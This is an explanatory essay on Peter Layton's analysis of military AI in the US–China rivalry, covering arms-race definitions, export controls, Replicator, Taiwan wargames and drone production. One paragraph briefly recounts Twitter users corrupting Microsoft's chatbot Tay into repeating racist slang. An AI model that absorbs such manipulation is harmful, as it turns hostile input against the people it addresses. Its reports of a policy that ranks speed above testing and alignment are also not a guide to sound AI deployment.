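# Peter Layton on military AI and the rivalry between the United States and China

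## Who Peter Layton is and how he thinks AI changes war

Peter Layton is an Australian defence analyst who writes about how artificial intelligence (AI) and robots change the way armed forces fight. He is a retired group captain of the Royal Australian Air Force and a visiting fellow at the Griffith Asia Institute, part of Griffith University in Queensland. An undated profile, *Dr. Peter Layton*, lists experience with fast jets, maritime patrol and equipment projects, and a posting as a defence attaché. At the Pentagon he worked on force structure, the mix of units and equipment a military should have, and the US Secretary of Defense gave him the Exceptional Public Service Medal for this work. His doctorate is on grand strategy, or how a state matches its means to its aims over the long term. He wrote a book on the subject and taught it at the Eisenhower School, a college of the US National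 Defense University. The Lowy Institute, a Sydney think tank, says he won an essay prize from Britain's Royal United Services Institute in 2006.

The United States and China both treat AI as central to their military plans. Layton (2021) reported in *Fighting Artificial Intelligence Battles* that American defence spending on AI rose from about $600 million in 2016–17 to $2.5 billion in 2021–22. By then, China's government had adopted a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, wanted to move to "intelligentized" warfare, its term for war in which AI shapes sensing, decisions and weapons.

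Layton has never made the rivalry between the United States and China the main subject of a long work. His first extended treatment of military AI was *Algorithmic Warfare* (2018), a 74-page paper for the Australian air force, which he summarised a month later in the online journal *Over The Horizon*. In a 2021 paper for the Australian Defence College, he sketched how AI-equipped forces might fight at sea, on land and in the air. That year he also described the contest over military AI as an "experimentation race". In 2023 and 2024 he wrote short essays, some on current programmes such as Replicator, the Pentagon's effort to field thousands of cheap uncrewed systems. He and Ash Rossiter published a book, *Warfare in the Robotics Age*, in 2024.

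Little of the two papers is about China. The 2018 paper covers it in about seven pages, in a chapter that also covers Russia, and two of those pages are about surveillance of China's own population. The 2021 paper deals with China mainly on five of its roughly 85 pages: two on Chinese ambitions, two on PLA doctrine and one on computer chips. Layton wrote these passages for Australian officers concerned with other problems, so readers have to piece together his view of the rivalry.

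### What he means by AI

Layton uses "AI" to mean narrow AI, which is software that matches or beats people at a particular task, such as spotting objects in images, but struggles outside it. One of his examples is AlphaGo, the Google program that beat the world's best Go player but would have needed new training and code changes to play on a board of another size. In both papers, general AI, which could do any task as well as a person can, seemed to him several decades away.

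That division is now dated. Layton wrote before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and a language model that writes software, translates messages and describes photographs is hardly narrow in his sense. But his argument about what gives one side an advantage depends more on where the technology comes from than on how narrow it is.

Military AI comes mostly from commercial research. During the Cold War, armed forces paid for research and companies found civilian uses for the results. With AI the reverse happens, so armed forces no longer control how fast the technology develops, and a weapon may become obsolete because consumer electronics have advanced.

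AI is also useless to a soldier by itself. Layton borrows Carnegie Mellon University's idea of an "AI stack," in which sensors and networks perceive, data systems and machine learning decide, and planning and control systems act. Without any one layer, the others lose most of their value. He compares AI to electricity, which matters because of the machines it powers.

In 2018 Layton saw two ways to use AI in war. The modest one, which he calls "doing things better", puts AI into existing military networks because they collect far more data than people can read. One US Air Force sensor for watching cities needed 20 analysts working around the clock to get through a tenth of its imagery. The radical one, "doing better things", hands much of the fighting to large numbers of cheap uncrewed machines. A force could then accept losses again, after decades of spending on a few expensive ships and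 aircraft. A small rich country might field more combat power than a large poor one, and an ageing population would be less of a handicap.

Battles would also speed up, perhaps beyond what people can follow. But Layton doubts that they would run continuously at machine speed, because machines need fuel and ammunition, and somebody has to find out what the last attack achieved. He expects bursts of automated fighting, with pauses for humans to look at the results and choose the next move.

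### Why algorithms and training decide

In 2018, Layton argued that if everyone can get the hardware, neither side can keep an advantage in it for long. A company that develops a chip for driverless cars wants to recover its money before a better product arrives, so it sells the chip widely and quickly, and both armies and militias can buy it. That leaves software as the source of advantage. Layton concludes that the decisive factor is likely to be who has the best algorithms, the sequences of rules a machine uses to turn inputs into outputs.

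In older weapons, programmers wrote those rules. The Harpoon anti-ship missile of the 1970s could search for a ship and fly a complicated attack, but it followed fixed instructions. A machine learning algorithm instead builds its own test for warships from thousands of photographs labelled "warship", and different photographs produce a different test. Training therefore matters as well as the algorithm. In the April 2018 summary, Layton wrote that the key difference between two sides' intelligent machines would probably lie in their algorithms and the training behind them.

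Training can go wrong in ways that are hard to see from outside. Layton explains that an algorithm learns patterns in its data, which may not hold in the world. It gets a skewed picture from a small set of examples and an outdated one from old examples. Outsiders can also corrupt a machine that keeps learning in use. In 2016, Twitter users taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to repeat racist slang, and the company shut it down after 16 hours. A machine may also work well until it meets a situation its training didn't prepare it for, then fail suddenly and without warning.

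The following example is not Layton's, and its numbers are invented. Two forces buy the same drone, with the same camera, chip and learning algorithm. Force A trains its recognition software on 200,000 photographs of armoured vehicles, nearly all taken in the desert at midday. Force B has only 50,000 photographs, but it took them in rain, at dusk and under camouflage nets, with inflatable decoys mixed in. The two forces meet on a wooded coast, where each has hidden 100 vehicles among 100 decoys. A's drones find 60 of the real vehicles and mistake 40 decoys for vehicles. B's drones find 85 and mistake 10. If each side fires one missile at each object its drones identify as a vehicle, and every missile hits, A uses 100 missiles to destroy 60 vehicles and B uses 95 to destroy 85. In the desert, the result might well be reversed.

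B's lead lasts only until A changes its nets. By 2021 Layton was discussing this problem under its technical name, concept drift, in which a machine's accuracy falls as the world comes to differ from the data it learned from. Armed forces often fight in places for which they have few examples, and they may have no time to retrain the machine. A force therefore has to keep renewing any advantage in training, and how quickly it can gather fresh pictures and send out corrected software may matter more than how good its data and software were on the first day.

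The same reasoning weakens Layton's claim that China's data is a strategic asset. He expected the country to hold 20 per cent of the world's data by 2020 and 30 per cent by 2030. But he also warns that even a small change in a machine's task may require different data, and shopping records and street-camera footage, however plentiful, are of little use for teaching a machine about submarines.

A further limit on the claim comes from the same paper, in which Layton describes a 2005 online chess tournament open to any combination of people and computers. Two unremarkable players with three unremarkable machines won because they had worked out a better way of using the machines. Layton suggests from this that the design of human–machine teams could be the key to victory in future wars. Better algorithms may therefore give one side better machines without ensuring that it wins.

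### Whether hardware really is common to both sides

The weakest step in the 2018 argument is the premise that everyone has access to the hardware. Layton supplied some of the evidence against it in 2021, when he pointed out that AI chips are sold almost everywhere but come from very few places. The firms able to design and make the most advanced ones were in the United States, South Korea and Taiwan. China wanted to raise its domestic chip production from 10 per cent to 70 per cent by 2025, but it needed specialised tools from the United States, the Netherlands and Japan, and Washington was trying to stop it from getting them. Chinese plants could make 14-nanometre chips at the time, while the most advanced chips were at 5 nanometres (smaller is more advanced). Layton concluded that American weapons could use the latest designs, while China faced limits.

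Yet one page earlier he advises planners to assume that an adversary's AI may be as good as their own or better. The two statements are compatible because training an AI takes different hardware from running it. The chip inside a drone only has to run a finished program, and Layton notes that such chips are small and fairly cheap and use little power. Training a large general model takes a data centre full of the most advanced chips, so export controls hinder training much more than they hinder drones.

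Events since 2025 support that distinction. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that anyone could download and that came close to OpenAI's o1 on mathematics and programming tests. DeepSeek achieved this even though it had trained R1's base model on Nvidia chips with performance reduced to satisfy American export rules. But access to the best American models has narrowed. In September 2025 Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, stopped serving companies under majority Chinese ownership, wherever they operate. At the end of 2026 the best models that anyone can download are Chinese, and they trail the strongest American ones by some months.

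The value of a lead of months depends on the job. It could matter a good deal to a force that wants the most capable general model available, for instance to search an enemy's software for flaws. For a drone that has to recognise a truck in the rain, the right training photographs probably matter more. Layton's claim holds up best for small machines with one task, because large general models depend on computing power as well as algorithms and data.

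### From AI battles to a slower robotics age

Layton sums up AI's role in the 2021 battle concepts as "find and fool". A defender scatters cheap sensors across land, sea and air, uses AI to pick targets out of the clutter, and strikes them from long range once a human commander approves. An attacker responds with many small groups of people and robots that disperse, gather to strike and spread false signals.

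The 2018 paper ended by telling readers to buckle up. Rossiter and Layton (2024) are much more restrained in *Warfare in the Robotics Age*, which they offer partly to counter hype. They argue that the power of robots to revolutionise war in the near term is still largely potential. They expect robots to matter, but think armed forces will take longer to adopt them than many analysts expect. They cite Amara's law, the observation that people overestimate a technology's effect in the short run and underestimate it in the long run.

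Their reasons have more to do with armies than with engineering. A technology can spread around the world without every force being able to use it. Night-vision goggles gave American soldiers an advantage in the dark until everybody had them. Aircraft carriers were harder to adopt, and even the Soviet navy had trouble learning to operate them. The authors think advanced military robots will place heavy demands on the forces that adopt them, and that only a handful of states can produce real breakthroughs. It is also unclear whether the pioneers will benefit most, because a state that comes later can copy what works and avoid their failures.

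This differs considerably from the 2018 account, in which hardware was widely available and algorithms distinguished the two sides. In the book, access to hardware is only a first step, because a force may own excellent robots and still organise itself as if it had none. Military organisations resist changes that threaten their established branches. The Italian air-power theorist Giulio Douhet, for example, admitted in 1927 that six years earlier he had toned down his case for aircraft to avoid offending his superiors. Rossiter and Layton think it may take a serious military upset to make armed forces move faster on robots, much as Prussia reformed its army only after the collapse of 1806.

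## Whether the United States and China are in an AI arms race

Rossiter and Layton doubt that the pioneers of military robots will necessarily gain the most. American officials tend to be more confident that being first brings an advantage, and some call the contest with China over AI an arms race. Whether it is one depends partly on how "arms race" is defined.

### What would count as an arms race

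Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the team behind the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, rejects the term "arms race" for AI in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021). He starts from Michael Wallace's 1979 definition, in which two or more countries simultaneously increase their military spending abnormally fast because of each other, not for domestic reasons. The countries must also be roughly comparable in strength and have closely linked foreign and defence policies. Wallace put normal growth in military spending at 4 to 5 per cent a year after inflation. In an arms race, it exceeds 10 per cent and can reach 20 or 25. The definition fits Britain and Germany's battleship building before the First World War and the nuclear competition between the United States and the Soviet Union.

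Scharre thinks the United States and China arguably meet the conditions for an arms race that concern strength and policy, but that spending on AI is far too low. Bloomberg Government estimated that the Pentagon spent $5 billion on AI research and development in the 2020 fiscal year, about 0.7 per cent of a budget of over $700 billion. Private companies spent much more, but mostly not on weapons. AI is also harder to count than missiles.

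Layton's figures for American defence spending on AI are lower, presumably because his source counted differently. They imply growth of about 33 per cent a year between 2016–17 and 2021–22, well above Wallace's threshold. But Wallace was measuring whole military budgets, and a small part of a budget can grow very quickly without straining a country's finances.

In an October 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Scharre said AI made up roughly 1 per cent of the US defence budget and described the rivalry as an "adoption competition". Layton's term, "experimentation race", covers an earlier stage. Armed forces experiment to find out what AI is good for, and adopt it by retraining and reorganising to use what they have learned. A force can do well at experiments and then fail to adopt the result. The US Navy's X-47B demonstrator drone, for example, could take off from and land on aircraft carriers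 by itself. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist, recounts in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) that the navy passed over an armed successor and bought a drone that refuels crewed fighters.

### How Layton's wording changed

Layton first described the rivalry in *US-China competition is all about us*, which the Lowy Institute published on 7 December 2018 and which does not mention AI. He denied that a new Cold War was beginning. Hostile parties in a conflict fight each other, he argued, whereas competitors try to win something outside themselves, like athletes after a prize. For the United States and China, the prize is global leadership, which other countries grant and nobody can take by force. He added that the two would have to cooperate even to compete, since both depend on international trade.

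He wrote this during Donald Trump's first term and was mostly discussing trade and alliances, so it isn't firm evidence of his views on military AI. It also fits poorly with a later Lowy Institute essay, from 2023, in which he wrote that the future war of most concern to the United States was a battle for Taiwan. A force preparing for that battle is preparing to fight China, whatever the two governments want from third countries.

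By 2021, Layton had described the military contest as "not yet an arms race" and more of an "experimentation race", in which countries were testing many AI systems and setting up research centres. He wrote this in an article on naval warfare and used almost the same words in *The Artificial Intelligence Battlespace*, a commentary for the Royal United Services Institute. "Not yet" implies that an arms race could follow, but in neither piece does he define an arms race or say what would turn the experimentation race into one.

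The phrase "arms race" then appears in The Strategist's *Artificial intelligence at war* (2024), which opens with a "global arms race under way to work out how best to use" AI for military purposes. The essay's authorship is unconfirmed, but it is probably Layton's, since it uses his "find-and-fool" much as he does. If so, his wording changed more than his view. The competition is still over knowledge of how to use AI, as it was in 2021, and the essay contains no claim that Washington and Beijing are outspending each other.

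By 2024, the learning was happening in the wars in Gaza and Ukraine rather than in trials and research centres. The essay draws its evidence from these wars and describes them as accelerating the race. Layton had also returned to the large numbers of cheap machines he wrote about in 2018. His 2023 essay argues for them partly because China could bring far more ships and aircraft to a war over Taiwan than the distant United States could. A contest in numbers is closer to an arms race in Wallace's sense than anything Layton described in 2021, although he never draws that conclusion himself.

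### Whether it pays to be first

In the 2021 naval article, Layton suggests that there "may be a considerable first-mover advantage" for the country that first understands AI well enough to change forces built around people and adopt AI warfighting. This suggestion rests on several assumptions, each of which can be challenged partly from his own work.

Layton assumes that AI rewards forces that reorganise around it. Some support comes from a US Army assessment, cited in *Fighting Artificial Intelligence Battles*, that an AI-enabled land force has about ten times the combat power of one without AI. But an advantage over an enemy without AI is little guide to a war in which both sides have it. Layton also expects armed forces to fit AI into their existing ways of fighting at first, and in the RUSI commentary he says the AI battlefield might be "more evolutionary than revolutionary". If the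 benefits of reorganising come late, rivals have time to catch up.

He also assumes that a country that understands AI will act on what it knows. The histories of the X-47B and the aircraft carrier give reason to doubt this. Horowitz recounts that Britain's navy invented the carrier in 1918 but saw it mainly as a way to launch planes to spot targets for battleships. The United States and Japan, which had invested less in battleships, turned it into a floating airfield. Leading militaries often struggle to make the case for disruptive change because they already believe they are ahead.

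The last assumption is that the advantage is large and lasts long enough to matter. Yet in 2023 Layton wrote that although the Americans lead in military developments, "others generally follow close behind". He said that much of the technology behind military robots is commercial and already widespread, and that controlling it would be impractical. His examples include the cheap drones that Iran sold to Russia.

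Horowitz gives the fullest account of what determines how long a lead lasts. In his "adoption capacity" theory, the spread of a military innovation depends on how much money it takes and how much an organisation has to change to use it. Civilian demand speeds up that spread. Railways spread quickly in the 19th century because companies wanted to ship goods, so no army could keep an advantage in them for long. Stealth aircraft have no civilian market, cost a great deal and are very hard to copy. If military AI comes mostly from commercial AI, Horowitz expects it to spread like the railways and the first mover's advantage to shrink.

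Layton also allows that, under some conditions, the United States or China could hold a lead for longer. Software that coordinates a whole battle at machine speed may have no civilian equivalent, and even ordinary image recognition needs protection against jamming and deception before soldiers can rely on it. Training may also need so much computing power that only the richest countries can afford it.

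Layton's two statements are compatible if the scarce resource is knowledge of how to use AI. An army can buy drones in a few weeks and still take years to reorganise around them. Horowitz's history supports this. Most European armies had railways, rifles and the telegraph at about the same time in the mid-19th century, but Prussia was the first to combine them to move forces quickly. Other armies then reorganised in the same way. So a lead in knowing how to use a technology can last longer than a lead in equipment, but rivals can copy the methods too, especially when they can watch them being used in a war.

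Scharre is close to this position. He told Rodriguez that in such changes, finding the best way to use a technology matters more than having it first. Layton could reply that he said the advantage would go to the first country to understand AI, not the first to own it. But he doesn't estimate in his texts how long that advantage would last, so his claim that it would be "considerable" is hard to test.

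### The Dreadnought comparison

In 2023 Layton described the Pentagon's Replicator programme as "a modern Dreadnought moment". HMS Dreadnought, a big-gun British battleship launched in 1906, "made all existing warships obsolete", in his words. Britain had the largest fleet, so the new ship wiped out much of the lead the Royal Navy had built up over decades and let its rivals compete on more equal terms. Germany began building its first battleships of the new type in 1907.

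Suppose, as an invented example, that the leading navy has 60 old battleships, its rival has 30, and a new type makes all 90 worthless. The leader builds four new ships a year, and the rival starts two years later. The leader is then eight ships ahead instead of 30, and it keeps that lead as long as both build four a year. If the rival builds five a year, it draws level ten years after the leader began.

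Britain stayed ahead of Germany until war came in 1914, but only by continuing to outbuild it. Waiting would not have been safer, because the United States and Japan were already working on ships with similar guns. For the United States today, the comparison suggests that moving first may be necessary and still reduce its lead, since it has the most money invested in crewed ships and aircraft that robots might make obsolete.

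The comparison also fits badly with the idea of an experimentation race. Once Dreadnought was afloat, every navy could see what to build and count what the others had, so the contest became one of building more ships. Scharre cites it as a textbook arms race. Nobody has a settled design for an AI-enabled force that others can reproduce in larger numbers. The 2024 essay describes a race to "work out how best to use" AI, which implies that the experiments are still going on.

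There is also no agreed way to tell who is ahead. *AI and Arms Races*, from the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) in Washington, lists possible measures such as research spending, manufacturing and the number of military systems in use. It finds that the results are mixed but point to an American lead, and warns that carefully chosen statistics can support almost any story. Horowitz warns that this uncertainty may lead a country to assume the worst, since it can watch a rival build an aircraft carrier but can't easily watch it improve an algorithm. He expects countries to feel pressure to hurry even if AI spreads slowly, because they would fear a rival gaining a lead they can't close. If it spreads fast, he expects them to hurry to keep up.

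### The Pentagon's race in 2026

In January 2026 the US government used the disputed term "arms race" in official policy. The AI strategy of the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, is a memo in which its secretary, Pete Hegseth, refers to "the AI arms race". He says that "speed wins" because military AI will be a race for the foreseeable future. He mentions "adversaries" but does not name China.

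Most of Hegseth's orders, however, concern experimentation and adoption. He wants the department to treat learning speed and adoption rates as decisive, and to put the newest commercial models into service within 30 days of public release. One project, Swarm Forge, pairs elite units with technology companies to find and test new ways of fighting. Exercises that make no serious use of AI may lose funding. He also tells the department to redesign its methods as if today's AI had existed when they were first devised, which is very close to the reorganisation Layton envisaged in 2021. As evidence about the rivalry, the memo therefore supports Layton's older phrase better than its own.

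Scharre warned in 2021 that belief in an arms race could lead armed forces to skimp on testing, even if no race existed. He gives the example of the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like a plane. Under time pressure, its developers ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow around the rotors. That airflow later caused a crash that killed 19 people. Hegseth lists testing and certification rules among the "blockers" that the department must remove when they slow fielding. He writes that moving too slowly is a bigger risk than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not reliably do what people intend. In the RUSI commentary, Layton responds to enthusiasts for speed by arguing that enemies will fill the battlefield with decoys, so autonomous weapons will need constant human checking, and unreliable ones will be of little military use.

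Scharre's argument about money has also weakened. In April 2026 the Department of War's *Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) set out a request for $46 billion for AI infrastructure and $53.6 billion for drones and defences against them. Two smaller AI items bring the sum to $102.5 billion, about 7 per cent of the total request of $1,450 billion. The AI items alone make up 3.4 per cent, several times Scharre's figures, although the categories differ from those behind his estimates. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) put the whole request 42 per cent above the current year's budget, far beyond Wallace's threshold.

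The $102.5 billion was only requested, though, and all of it was in a one-off package separate from the regular budget. In June, Novelly (2026) reported in *‘A terrible risk’* that senators in charge of defence funding doubted such a package would pass. The bill summarised in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* moves nearly $69 billion of the $350 billion package into the regular budget, for purposes including missile defence as well as drones. The committee's *Explanatory Statement* describes the resulting budget as the largest of its kind in real terms, but at 3.22 per cent of the economy it is well below the Cold War average.

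Much of the proposed increase also has little to do with AI. The package included $113 billion for defence industry and $47 billion for munitions, more than it included for AI and drones together. And Wallace's definition requires abnormal growth on both sides. China's official defence budget rose by 7.2 per cent in 2025, faster than his historical norm but too slow to count as an arms race. However, many foreign analysts think the official figure leaves out a good deal of military spending.

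## Which side Layton thinks AI favours

Many Chinese strategists see AI as a chance to catch up with the US military or pass it. Yuan reports in *China and AI-Military Integration* that they hope to "overtake on a curve", like a driver who passes a faster car at a bend.

In his 2018 and 2021 papers and his 2023 essays, Layton credits China and the United States with particular advantages, most of them conditional, but does not predict that AI will favour either side overall. He comes closest to a verdict in 2023, when he argues that cheap robots could make up for America's lack of numbers in a war over Taiwan.

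### What China wants from AI

The PLA divides its modernisation into three overlapping stages. Mechanization gave it modern ships, tanks and aircraft, informatization linked them through data networks, and intelligentization adds AI. Layton treats this doctrine only briefly. Bresnick (2024) reports in *China's Military AI Roadblocks* that the PLA had released no official guidance on intelligentized warfare by 2024 and keeps its definition deliberately vague. Most of the detail therefore comes from Chinese military writing and purchasing documents.

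Koichiro Takagi, a colonel in Japan's army, read about 370 articles on military theory that the PLA's official newspaper published in 2023. He reports in *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) that 132 of them discussed AI, with 40 covering its use in commanders' decisions and 27 covering uncrewed weapons. Some writers expect AI to run a battle from planning to execution one day. Others warn that battlefield data is unlabelled and full of enemy deception, which is close to Layton's worry about training. The optimists reply that a new kind of war may make such problems irrelevant, much as the car ended London's trouble with horse manure.

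*China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), draws on more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA made to suppliers in 2023 and 2024. The PLA wanted tools to find American ships and submarines, counter American satellites and help officers choose targets. One request was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Most of the projects had small budgets, and many had deadlines of three to six months, so Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul think the PLA is mainly experimenting, which fits Layton's "experimentation race" well.

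These requests show what the PLA wants, but not whether any supplier delivered a system that works. The collection also includes no classified purchases or major weapons. State-owned companies still lead in AI-related military contracts, though CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China’s Military-Civil Fusion* finds that newer private suppliers also seem to play a substantial part.

Chinese experts have been fairly open about what holds the PLA back. Bresnick studied 59 Chinese journal articles from 2020 to 2022 on obstacles to military AI. The experts who wrote them complained about poor military data, inadequate sensors and weak testing, and many thought the PLA was behind the US military. The articles are now old, and some of these experts would have had no access to secret programmes. But the shortage of data persists. Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul (2026), in *China’s AI Arsenal*, point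 out that military AI needs data that nobody can collect from the internet, such as the electronic signatures of enemy radars.

### Layton's argument about numbers

On 28 August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then the US deputy secretary of defense, announced Replicator. She promised to field "multiple thousands" of "attritable autonomous systems" within 18 to 24 months, on land, at sea, in the air and in space. An attritable system is built for reuse but is cheap enough to risk losing. Hicks wanted the programme to deter China as well as to prepare for war. She said China's leaders should wake up every day, consider the risks of aggression and conclude that "today is not the day".

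Layton responded within days in two essays, one for the Lowy Institute and the other for The Conversation, a website where academics write for the public. He argues that China is close to Taiwan and has more people, tanks, ships and missiles than the United States could easily bring there. American equipment may be better, but, as Layton (2023) writes in *US military plans to unleash thousands of autonomous war robots*, "China wins on quantity". High quality also tends to mean small numbers. In the Lowy essay, he gives the example of Australia's Triton surveillance drone, which costs A$180 million, so the country can afford only a few.

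Replicator would then supply the missing numbers. Layton adds that, according to recent wargames, large swarms of robots "could be the decisive element" in defeating a Chinese invasion.

Much of this is the Pentagon's reasoning, which Layton reports without objecting. He writes of the numbers "considered necessary" to win, but doesn't say who considers them necessary or how many that would be. The main objection is that China could build swarms too, and Layton himself calls it an obvious candidate to follow because of its "great strength in both artificial intelligence and combat drone production". He doesn't discuss what would happen to the American gain if it did.

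### What the wargames tested

Layton links to a single news report for the wargames, TWZ's *Massive Drone Swarm Over Strait Decisive In Taiwan Conflict Wargames*, from May 2022. The report's main source is David Ochmanek, a former Pentagon official working at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that ran simulations with the US Air Force.

Ochmanek thought American and allied forces might have only a week to ten days to defeat an invasion. They would have to find and sink hundreds of ships without first winning control of the air, because China's missiles would threaten any aircraft that came close. In RAND's design, about 1,000 drones that look like F-35 fighters on radar fly over Taiwan and the strait, ahead of the crewed aircraft. Chinese crews must either use up expensive missiles shooting at the drones or let them find the invasion ships and pass the positions to real F-35s, which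 can then attack without revealing themselves by switching on their own radars.

The drones share what they see through a network in which neighbouring drones are never more than 10 kilometres apart. RAND tested eight classes of radio against jamming and concluded that cheap commercial radios could keep the network connected.

Cost matters as much as technology. In Defense News' *Can Cheap Drones Be the Answer to Tensions in the Taiwan Strait?* (2023), Andrew Hoehn and Thom Shanker interviewed Clint Hinote, the general who led the air force's work on the problem. Before the cheap-drone idea, he said, "we were losing the wargames faster". He expected each drone to cost about $500,000 and the Chinese missile needed to destroy it to cost a few million. At those prices, 1,000 drones cost $500 million, and China would spend $2 billion to destroy them all if it fired one $2 million missile at each.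 But if China had an interceptor drone that could destroy each one for $100,000 (an invented price), it would spend only $100 million and have the cost advantage.

The American side won the air force's 2020 game, and the swarm was an important reason. Later reports called the victory "pyrrhic" because the winners lost so many people and so much equipment. Ochmanek also admitted that nobody had solved the threat Chinese missiles posed to American air bases.

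Most of the drones in these games were sensors and decoys, and crewed aircraft, which need bases, did much of the shooting. So the games support the claim that a swarm can make an existing force much more effective, but they don't show that robots can make up for the ships and aircraft the United States lacks, as Layton's talk of "numbers" implies they can. TWZ's account of the game also mentions no Chinese swarm, although TWZ warns that the PLA might well use one.

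Later exercises reached more cautious conclusions. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, ran its own Taiwan exercise and concluded that drones would play a critical role in several missions (CNAS, 2024). OODA Loop's *The Drone Swarm Architecture Could Define a Taiwan Conflict* calls that role "pivotal but insufficient". In March 2026 the Atlantic Council's *Aquatic Tiger* (2026) similarly found that long-range underwater drones would be useful in large numbers but not decisive. They did well at surveillance before the war and at swarming attacks in narrow passages, but the shallow water of the Taiwan Strait left them exposed.

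### What Replicator delivered

When the Replicator programme was days old, Layton wrote in the Lowy essay that it "is quickly building thousands" of robots. By its deadline in August 2025, it had delivered hundreds.

That figure comes from T.S. Allen, who ran the first phase and left shortly before the deadline. He said thousands more were on contract and still being produced, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD touts ‘successful transition’ for Replicator initiative* (2025). The exact number is secret. Some members of Congress complained that they could learn little about the programme, and the Congressional Research Service warned that this could raise doubts about whether the Pentagon had properly analysed what it was buying. Replicator's defenders told The Washington Times (2025) that its more important job was to change how the Pentagon buys new technology, which may be true but isn't the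 benefit Layton was counting on.

The Pentagon has since reorganised this work several times. It first moved Replicator to a new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group under Special Operations Command. In July 2026, Hegseth ordered the creation of a single manager for uncrewed systems, as Williams (2026) reported in *Under new management*. In September he proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would rank alongside the Pentagon's 11 existing combatant commands, such as the one for the Indo-Pacific. It is due to start work late in 2027, according to Trevithick (2026) in *Vision For New Autonomous Warfare Command Laid Out By Pentagon*.

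Deliveries have grown, but the largest announced batch went to the Middle East. In November 2026 the Pentagon said it had sent more than 25,000 systems to Central Command, which covers that region. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Unit Delivers Over 25,000 Drones and Counter-Drone Systems to CENTCOM* (2026) reported that more than 24,000 of them were defences against drones. The rest included some 1,300 one-way attack drones and just over 100 uncrewed boats and submarines.

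A separate scheme, the Drone Dominance Program, is buying small attack drones and aims for more than 200,000 by 2027. People often cite it as an example of American slowness. Andreas Urbanski, who has worked for Google and Airbus, wrote in RUSI's *The Next China Shock Will Hit Defence* that fewer than 3,000 of the 22,320 drones ordered had arrived by mid-2026. That figure looks right for June, since Edwards (2026) reported on 18 June, in *DOW Accepts 1st Batch of UAS, Advances Drone Dominance Program Gauntlet II*, that the Pentagon had accepted a first batch and shipped nearly 2,000 more.

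The figure soon went out of date, as companies had delivered 13,440 drones, or 60 per cent of the order, by 25 August, though some were awaiting inspection. The deliveries were still late, because the target was to complete the order within four and a half months of a competition that ended in March. Roblin (2026), in *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners*, attributes the delay to a shortage of parts. American law bars the military from using cheap Chinese components, and other suppliers can't yet make enough motors, batteries and chips.

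Even if they had arrived on time, these drones could not have done the job in RAND's simulations. In the programme's first competition, only 24 per cent of them flew 10 kilometres. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program*, reported that all 11 models tested at long distance in the second competition reached 15 kilometres. The Taiwan Strait is about 130 kilometres across at its narrowest. Such drones could help defend a beach, but only if they were already on the island when the fighting began.

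Layton's point about distance therefore applies to robots as well as ships. A small, cheap aircraft usually has a short range. Hinote's drones could be cheap partly because they would take off from Taiwan. China can launch from its own coast and replace its losses from factories on the same landmass. The United States has to store its robots near the battle in advance or carry them across the Pacific.

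### Chinese factories and American experience

Urbanski thinks China is best placed to win a war of machines, because it can combine AI with robotics and build the resulting machines in enormous numbers. In 2024 its factories installed 295,000 industrial robots, about nine times as many as American factories did. China also makes at least 90 per cent of the permanent magnets that drone motors need, and has tightened export controls on rare earths, the metals used in those magnets.

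Factory robots aren't weapons, and some of Urbanski's other evidence, such as sales of humanoid robots, has little to do with Taiwan. The war in Ukraine better shows how much access to Chinese parts matters. According to Reuters' *Pentagon says US industry still years from matching Ukraine’s wartime output* (2026), Travis Metz, who runs the Drone Dominance Program, expected Ukraine to build six to seven million small attack drones in 2026, and his own programme to have ordered just under 200,000 in total by February 2027. At that rate, Ukraine would build as many drones as the programme's total order in about 12 days, and it relies heavily on Chinese components to build them.

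Bresnick and his colleagues found that the PLA is also asking for large quantities of small, cheap drones, much as the Pentagon did with Replicator, which was meant to offset the PLA's advantage. The PLA's exercises now include four-legged robots that reportedly scout ahead of infantry, clear obstacles and carry supplies. The National Interest's *China Is Preparing for a Robot-Led Taiwan Invasion* (2026) describes these exercises as preparation for sending machines ashore before people.

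Hinote's cost calculations would then work against the United States. Something like this has already happened in the war with Iran. Urbanski writes that the United States fired interceptors worth millions at drones worth a few thousand dollars each, and used up about half its stock of Patriot missiles. China could use cheap drones the same way against Taiwan and American bases. But it would still have to send its soldiers across the strait in ships, which are much easier to find than drones.

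*China's AI Arsenal* argues that the US military still has critical advantages in computing power, technical talent and operational experience. Experience may be the hardest of these to copy. An army has to train drone operators quickly, plan attacks and avoid shooting down its own machines, and the PLA has not fought a war since 1979. Its leaders distrust their officers' judgement and may be tempted to use AI to compensate, which could lead them into a serious mistake if the AI's assessment of the situation is wrong.

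Urbanski agrees that the United States leads in the software that lets machines operate by themselves, but expects the lead to shrink. Russia has a huge store of data from its drone war and needs Chinese parts, so China may be able to get some of the experience it lacks in exchange. He goes too far when he writes that America's lead in the most advanced AI models has "evaporated", since the best Chinese models are still some months behind. But Bresnick and his colleagues also warn that advantages in military technology may not last long. They criticise Washington for weakening one of its own advantages by declaring Anthropic a supply chain risk, which effectively barred the company from government work.

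On this evidence, American advantages are mostly in quality and Chinese ones in quantity. Layton expected cheap robots to correct this imbalance, and they still could if American industry learns to make the parts. Metz argues that getting from nothing to 200,000 drones is harder than expanding from there. However, in July 2026 the Pentagon tightened its rules to require American-made parts in military drones. This should make the United States less dependent on China in the long run, but it makes it harder to build large numbers soon.

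## What AI does to deterrence in the Indo-Pacific

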